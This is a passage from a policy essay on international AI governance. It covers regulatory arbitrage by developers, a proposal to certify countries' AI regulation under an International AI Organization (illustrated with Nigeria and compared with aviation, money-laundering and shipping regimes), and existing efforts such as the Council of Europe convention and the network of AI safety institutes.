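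The comparison with ships offers some reassurance, because inspectors in Rotterdam can board a Panamanian-flagged ship that docks there. Europe's AI Act similarly applies to foreign companies whose products reach Europe. Developers with customers in rich countries therefore have to deal with regulators there, though ClothOff has avoided doing so.

In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 United Nations University article, Tshilidzi Marwala warns more broadly that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to jurisdictions with fewer restrictions, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. The reasoning is plausible, but the article names no developer that has moved for this reason.

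Lancieri pays more attention to governments, which use AI rules to promote national interests while companies try to capture the rules for themselves. The American chip rule fits this description closely. Lancieri expects the tension between arbitrage and fragmentation to push countries with similar interests into clubs with common rules, but expects the high stakes to push them towards isolation. Lancieri takes historical examples from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing.

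*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the most practical account, describing ways to satisfy the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. One is to route the AI's output through a person abroad. A recruiter could run its screening program in Nairobi, where an employee would read each recommendation and email a decision to Paris. The company could then argue that only a human decision had reached the EU. The Act's drafters anticipated some of this and wrote that it should cover systems whose output is intended for use in Europe, but a nominal human decision could still make it unclear whether the Act applies.

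Yew and colleagues also describe moving computing offshore. A developer might train its models outside Europe because it is unclear whether European copyright law covers training elsewhere. The reason for that move would be copyright rather than AI safety. Using servers elsewhere has not always kept companies out of court. Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because it had processed people's photographs on remote servers, but the court let the case go ahead, since Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

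Large developers also seem to have little to gain from moving. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act costs up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models and adds as much as 17% to development costs. A small company might go to some trouble to avoid that, but a frontier developer would risk far more than it saved, since fines for the worst breaches can reach 7% of worldwide revenue. Yew and colleagues found "little documentation" of such avoidance in 2025, which they attribute partly to the Act being new.

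### What a relocated release would look like

The global safety floor would be affected most if a frontier developer released a model in a country because its rules were weak. Each sign of this also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A model comes out in a lax country months before Europe | Language, staffing or a dispute over data protection | Internal documents linking the order of release to safety assessments |
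| A developer trains or runs its models there | Cheap electricity or available chips | It turned down a stricter country with the same electricity and chips |
| The model has weaker safeguards there | Poor testing in the local language | The developer switched off a filter that it already had |
| The developer moves its headquarters there | Tax | It moved just after a safety law passed at home and kept its tax bill |

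No public case seems to meet this standard. Google and Meta held products back from the EU to avoid a strict market, not to find a lax one. xAI dealt with El Salvador as a customer. ClothOff is hard to reach legally but is not a frontier developer, and the Chinese companies wanted chips.

This absence is only partly reassuring. Developers have had little regulation to escape, because few countries have an AI law and the EU's AI Office got its enforcement powers only in August 2026. A company that picked a country for its weak rules would also probably not announce it.

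Outsiders could still learn something by recording when each new frontier model becomes available in cities such as Lagos, Jakarta, San Salvador and Lisbon, and which safety documents exist on that day. One late release in Lisbon would prove little, but if developers repeatedly released models first in the same few countries and finished their European assessments only afterwards, regulators would have grounds to demand the developers' internal documents.

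## A proposal to certify countries' AI regulation

Recording where each frontier model is first released could reveal a deployment haven, but it would not stop a country from becoming one. To prevent that, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an international body check whether each country regulates AI properly, and that its members restrict trade with countries that fail. The paper's twelve authors worked mostly at British and American universities and institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. They listed no institutions in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

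### How certification would work

The new body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators and companies. The proposal leaves out military AI and concentrates on frontier models, because Trager and colleagues expect countries to agree most easily about threats to public safety. In their example, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. AI companies that train on a large scale and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and the data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

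The IAIO would then audit each country, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them. In the United States, for example, it would audit the regulators who inspect OpenAI, but it would not certify OpenAI or ChatGPT. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Anyone who examines a frontier model closely may learn how to build one, and the United States would not want international staff to take that knowledge to its rivals. However, the IAIO might have to accept a government's standard even if the government would not explain the technical reasons for it.

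Trade restrictions would give the audits force. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, models and AI products. To be certified itself, a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law. Punishment would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it, whereas in most international agreements each member hopes that another will punish a rule-breaker. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement might not survive.

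Not every country would need to join at the start. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could found the IAIO and trade pressure could then bring in the rest.

### Nigeria applies

Suppose that the United States, the EU, Japan and most other rich countries have joined, and Nigeria applies for a certificate.

| What the IAIO would check | Nigeria's position | Result |
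|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier models, large AI companies and data centres | No AI statute | Fails |
| A regulator able to enforce them | Authorities that have fined Meta and a major bank, but none responsible for AI models | Fails |
| Monitoring of companies | No frontier developer to monitor; the IAIO could inspect data centres on Nigeria's behalf | Could pass with help |
| Penalties for offenders | Working tribunals, but no AI offences for them to punish | Fails |
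| Trade restrictions against other uncertified countries | None | Fails if the IAIO requires them |

The help in the third row is the most attractive part of the proposal for a poor country. At a government's request, IAIO staff would do the technical work of monitoring companies, so the government wouldn't have to pay to build and update its own agency. But Nigeria would still have to pass a statute and punish offenders itself, and the IAIO staff might have no law to apply for years.

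Nigeria's losses in the meantime would depend on how members worded their restrictions. Trager and colleagues describe the import rule in two ways. One version allows only certified countries in a product's AI supply chain, while the other requires any AI used to develop the product to have been trained in a certified country.

Suppose a Lagos company wants to sell fraud-detection software, built on OpenAI's model, to a bank in London. Under the training rule the sale could go ahead, because OpenAI trained the model in the United States. If the Lagos company had trained the model further on Nigerian payments, to stop it flagging legitimate ones, Britain might count that as training in Nigeria and refuse the software. Under the supply-chain rule Britain would probably refuse it either way. The scheme could therefore penalise the local adaptation that Nigerian lawyers say their banks' tools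 need.

Restrictions on exports to Nigeria could do more damage. A ban on chips alone would mainly hurt universities and companies that want their own data centres. If members also banned exports of models, the shopkeeper in Lagos could lose ChatGPT because Nigeria, where nobody trains frontier models, had not passed a law on training them.

Certification would also do little for the market traders whom a faulty loan program rejects, because the first standards would cover dangers to public safety. Trager and colleagues say, though, that countries could add other subjects as they reach agreement.

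### What happened in aviation, finance and shipping

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on organisations in three industries. Aviation is probably the closest match. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ban anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country's oversight falls short. The EU and China have related policies.

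As evidence that this works, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. These figures are weak evidence that audits work, because aircraft and navigation improved greatly over those 75 years and ICAO's compulsory audits began only in 1999.

Countries that failed provide better evidence. In 2007, after a run of fatal crashes, the FAA downgraded Indonesia and the EU banned all its airlines. The FAA restored Indonesia's rating in 2016, and the EU lifted the last of its bans in 2018. Indonesian oversight almost certainly improved, since two sceptical foreign regulators changed their minds. But well-run Indonesian airlines also lost years of business because of their government's failings. After Kenya received the FAA's top rating in 2017, Kenya Airways was able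 to begin direct flights to New York the next year.

Poor countries can also get help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and ICAO declared its most serious concern resolved. This did not end the EU's ban on all Kyrgyz airlines, which began in 2006 and was still in force in 2025.

The proposal's model in finance is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created to fight money laundering. It assesses countries' laws and how well they work, and puts weak performers on a public "grey" or "black" list. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. In a 2022 review, FATF concluded that countries had become much better at passing laws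 than at making them work. Rewarding countries for passing laws may encourage the "isomorphic mimicry" that the World Bank warns about, in which governments copy the form of working institutions without their function.

Joining the grey list also reduces a country's capital inflows by an estimated average of 7.6% of GDP, according to a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. Some of that fall may be due to the weaknesses that put the country on the list, but even a fraction of the loss would hurt. Nigeria was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025, and FATF added Kenya in February 2024. South Africa is the only African country among FATF's full members, so most of the African governments it judges have little say in its standards.

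In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments but has no power to enforce its standards. Port authorities enforce them by inspecting foreign ships and detaining dangerous ones. Ports in Europe and Canada rank flag states by their ships' inspection records and inspect ships from low-ranked states more often. About 9% of their inspections led to detention in 2000, compared with roughly 4% in the early 2020s. The comparison is imperfect because in 2011 the ports changed how they select ships, but it suggests that ships' standards rose.

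Port inspections have probably cost poor countries less than the other two systems, because inspectors detain only the unsafe ship, at its owner's expense, and other ships with the same flag can keep sailing. Liberia is one of the world's poorest countries, but its flag has a good record, partly because a company in Virginia runs its ship registry. That arrangement is the nearest precedent for the IAIO's offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf.

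Port inspections do not work on shipowners who avoid well-run ports. Many tankers that carry sanctioned oil have switched their registration to countries such as Gabon and Cameroon. AI developers could avoid inspection even more easily because chatbots, unlike airliners, can serve users in a country without physically entering it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to change. Customs officers cannot tell which AI model helped design a product, and an export ban cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

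The three cases give the proposal some support. Excluding countries from a valuable market can make governments change their laws and, in aviation, probably their practice. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others that found most treaties fail to produce their intended effects but those tied to trade do much better. The cases also suggest changing the proposal to judge individual products, as port inspectors judge ships. The Lagos company could then submit its fraud-detection software for testing while Nigeria worked on its law.

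### Punishing countries that cannot comply

The scheme would treat a government that attracts reckless developers the same as one with a dozen overworked officials. Trager and colleagues answer that countries could join cheaply by using the IAIO's monitoring service, and that the IAIO would send experts to help them write rules, as ICAO does. This would help a country that lacks engineers more than one whose parliament is slow.

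A graded certificate would help more. A country with no large data centres might only have to promise to license any that it later allowed. That promise would still prevent the country from becoming a haven, at least for training, and Nigeria could probably meet the requirement with a short statute.

World Trade Organization rules also favour a milder approach. Members might have to show that their restrictions have an important purpose, help achieve it, and limit trade no more than necessary. Trager and colleagues think well-designed controls would probably pass. But Nigeria could argue that members did not need to refuse its software as well, because withholding large numbers of chips would be enough to stop anyone from training a dangerous model there.

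### Getting American and Chinese consent

Trager and colleagues admit that powerful countries have conflicting interests in AI, and that some might use the IAIO's audits to learn about rivals' companies. They would have national regulators inspect companies and might give the countries with the most advanced AI industries a larger say, much as the IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. They would also give countries without frontier AI a voice. If a worldwide agreement proved impossible, like-minded countries could form a club.

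If the United States stayed outside the club, it would fail the first check, as Nigeria would, because it has no federal licensing of frontier models. European members would then have to refuse products made with American AI, including much of what their own companies use. They would almost certainly make an exception, so the restrictions would apply only to countries that members could exclude without much harm to themselves.

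Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a US government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Washington already restricts chip sales by country without the approval of an international body. It might prefer that freedom to a system in which foreign auditors could also fail the United States.

### Pushing countries towards another supplier

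If China stayed out of the scheme, an excluded country could buy Chinese AI instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that meeting the standards would cost Nigeria $30 million a year and exclusion would cost it $200 million, so it would join. If Chinese companies could replace nine-tenths of what it lost, exclusion would cost only $20 million and Nigeria would stay out. The shopkeeper would then use a chatbot from a developer outside the scheme, which might have weaker safeguards, so the scheme could lower the safety floor.

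The threat loses force if China joins, because no major supplier would then be outside. If the IAIO's monitoring service cut Nigeria's compliance cost from $30 million to $10 million, Nigeria would join even with Chinese suppliers available. For the founding members, paying for that service could be better value than enforcing a ban.

### What governments have built instead

No government seems to have taken up the proposal. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start a process that would settle the IAIO's structure within six months. The Bletchley Park summit that November produced a declaration. Researchers still cite the proposal, for example in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). According to Schwab and colleagues, Chatham House thinks meaningful coordination will become feasible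 only after a cross-border AI crisis, because companies hold the data on their models, the great powers are rivals and international institutions have no enforcement power.

| | Binding | Check on governments | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (proposed) | Through members' own laws | Audits of laws and regulators | Lost trade |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | Reports to a conference of the parties | None |
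| African Union strategy | No | None | None |
| ASEAN guidance | No | None | None |
| Network of AI institutes | No | None | None |

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* describes it as the first legally binding international agreement on making AI systems respect democratic values. The convention covers human rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination.

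The convention is not yet binding because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In October 2026, Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU, which Council of Europe (2026) announced that May. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The United States has signed but not ratified. The list does not include China or any African country.

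Even after it takes effect, the convention might require little of OpenAI. Each party can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other appropriate measures. Norway chose to apply the principles directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Shoppers and patients in Europe should therefore notice little change.

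Schwab and colleagues report that eleven countries from outside the Council took part in writing the text, five of them Latin American and the rest rich members of the OECD. None came from Africa, or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee in 2025, after the convention had opened for signature. Other countries may join later, but on terms they did not help write, as with FATF.

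The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 came from African experts and has different priorities. Okolo and Raji say it covers environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use, and risks to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. The EU's risk levels do not treat these as separate categories. The strategy is only guidance, but Okolo and Raji see it as a foundation for a binding regional agreement. Thirteen African countries had national strategies or draft policies by July 2025. A common African position would give these governments more influence in any negotiations over an IAIO.

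The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has also published guidance on AI, but its members dealt with Grok separately. Trajano warns that without common standards, vulnerable people may go unprotected where safeguards are weakest, and wants ASEAN to cooperate on enforcement, building on its declaration on protecting children online. In January this could have been as simple as sharing a list of demands. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each obtained their own promises, and with a shared list each could have asked for the best of the three.

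Shared testing has gone furthest in practice. Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Kenya is the only African member (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). When the network formed, Kenya's Ambassador Thigo described it as a way to make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", according to Kenya News Agency.

Kenya has taken part in actual tests. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A shopkeeper who writes in Yoruba needs this kind of test. Another test covered AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks, and looked at fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (same department, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

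The network has since narrowed its purpose. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports that members have agreed on practices for automated tests. In July 2026 they published their first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), which advises outside evaluators on how to test models.

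None of this lets Kenya demand a model from OpenAI or order the company to fix one, and the network does not certify countries or companies. Kenya benefits by gaining practical experience, which Nigeria and Bangladesh could also use. Few countries have officials who have worked with colleagues from Britain and Japan to test the kind of product that frontier companies make. If other African governments wanted to pool inspectors, they could follow the example of Kenya and its neighbours, which already share an aviation safety agency in Entebbe, Uganda.
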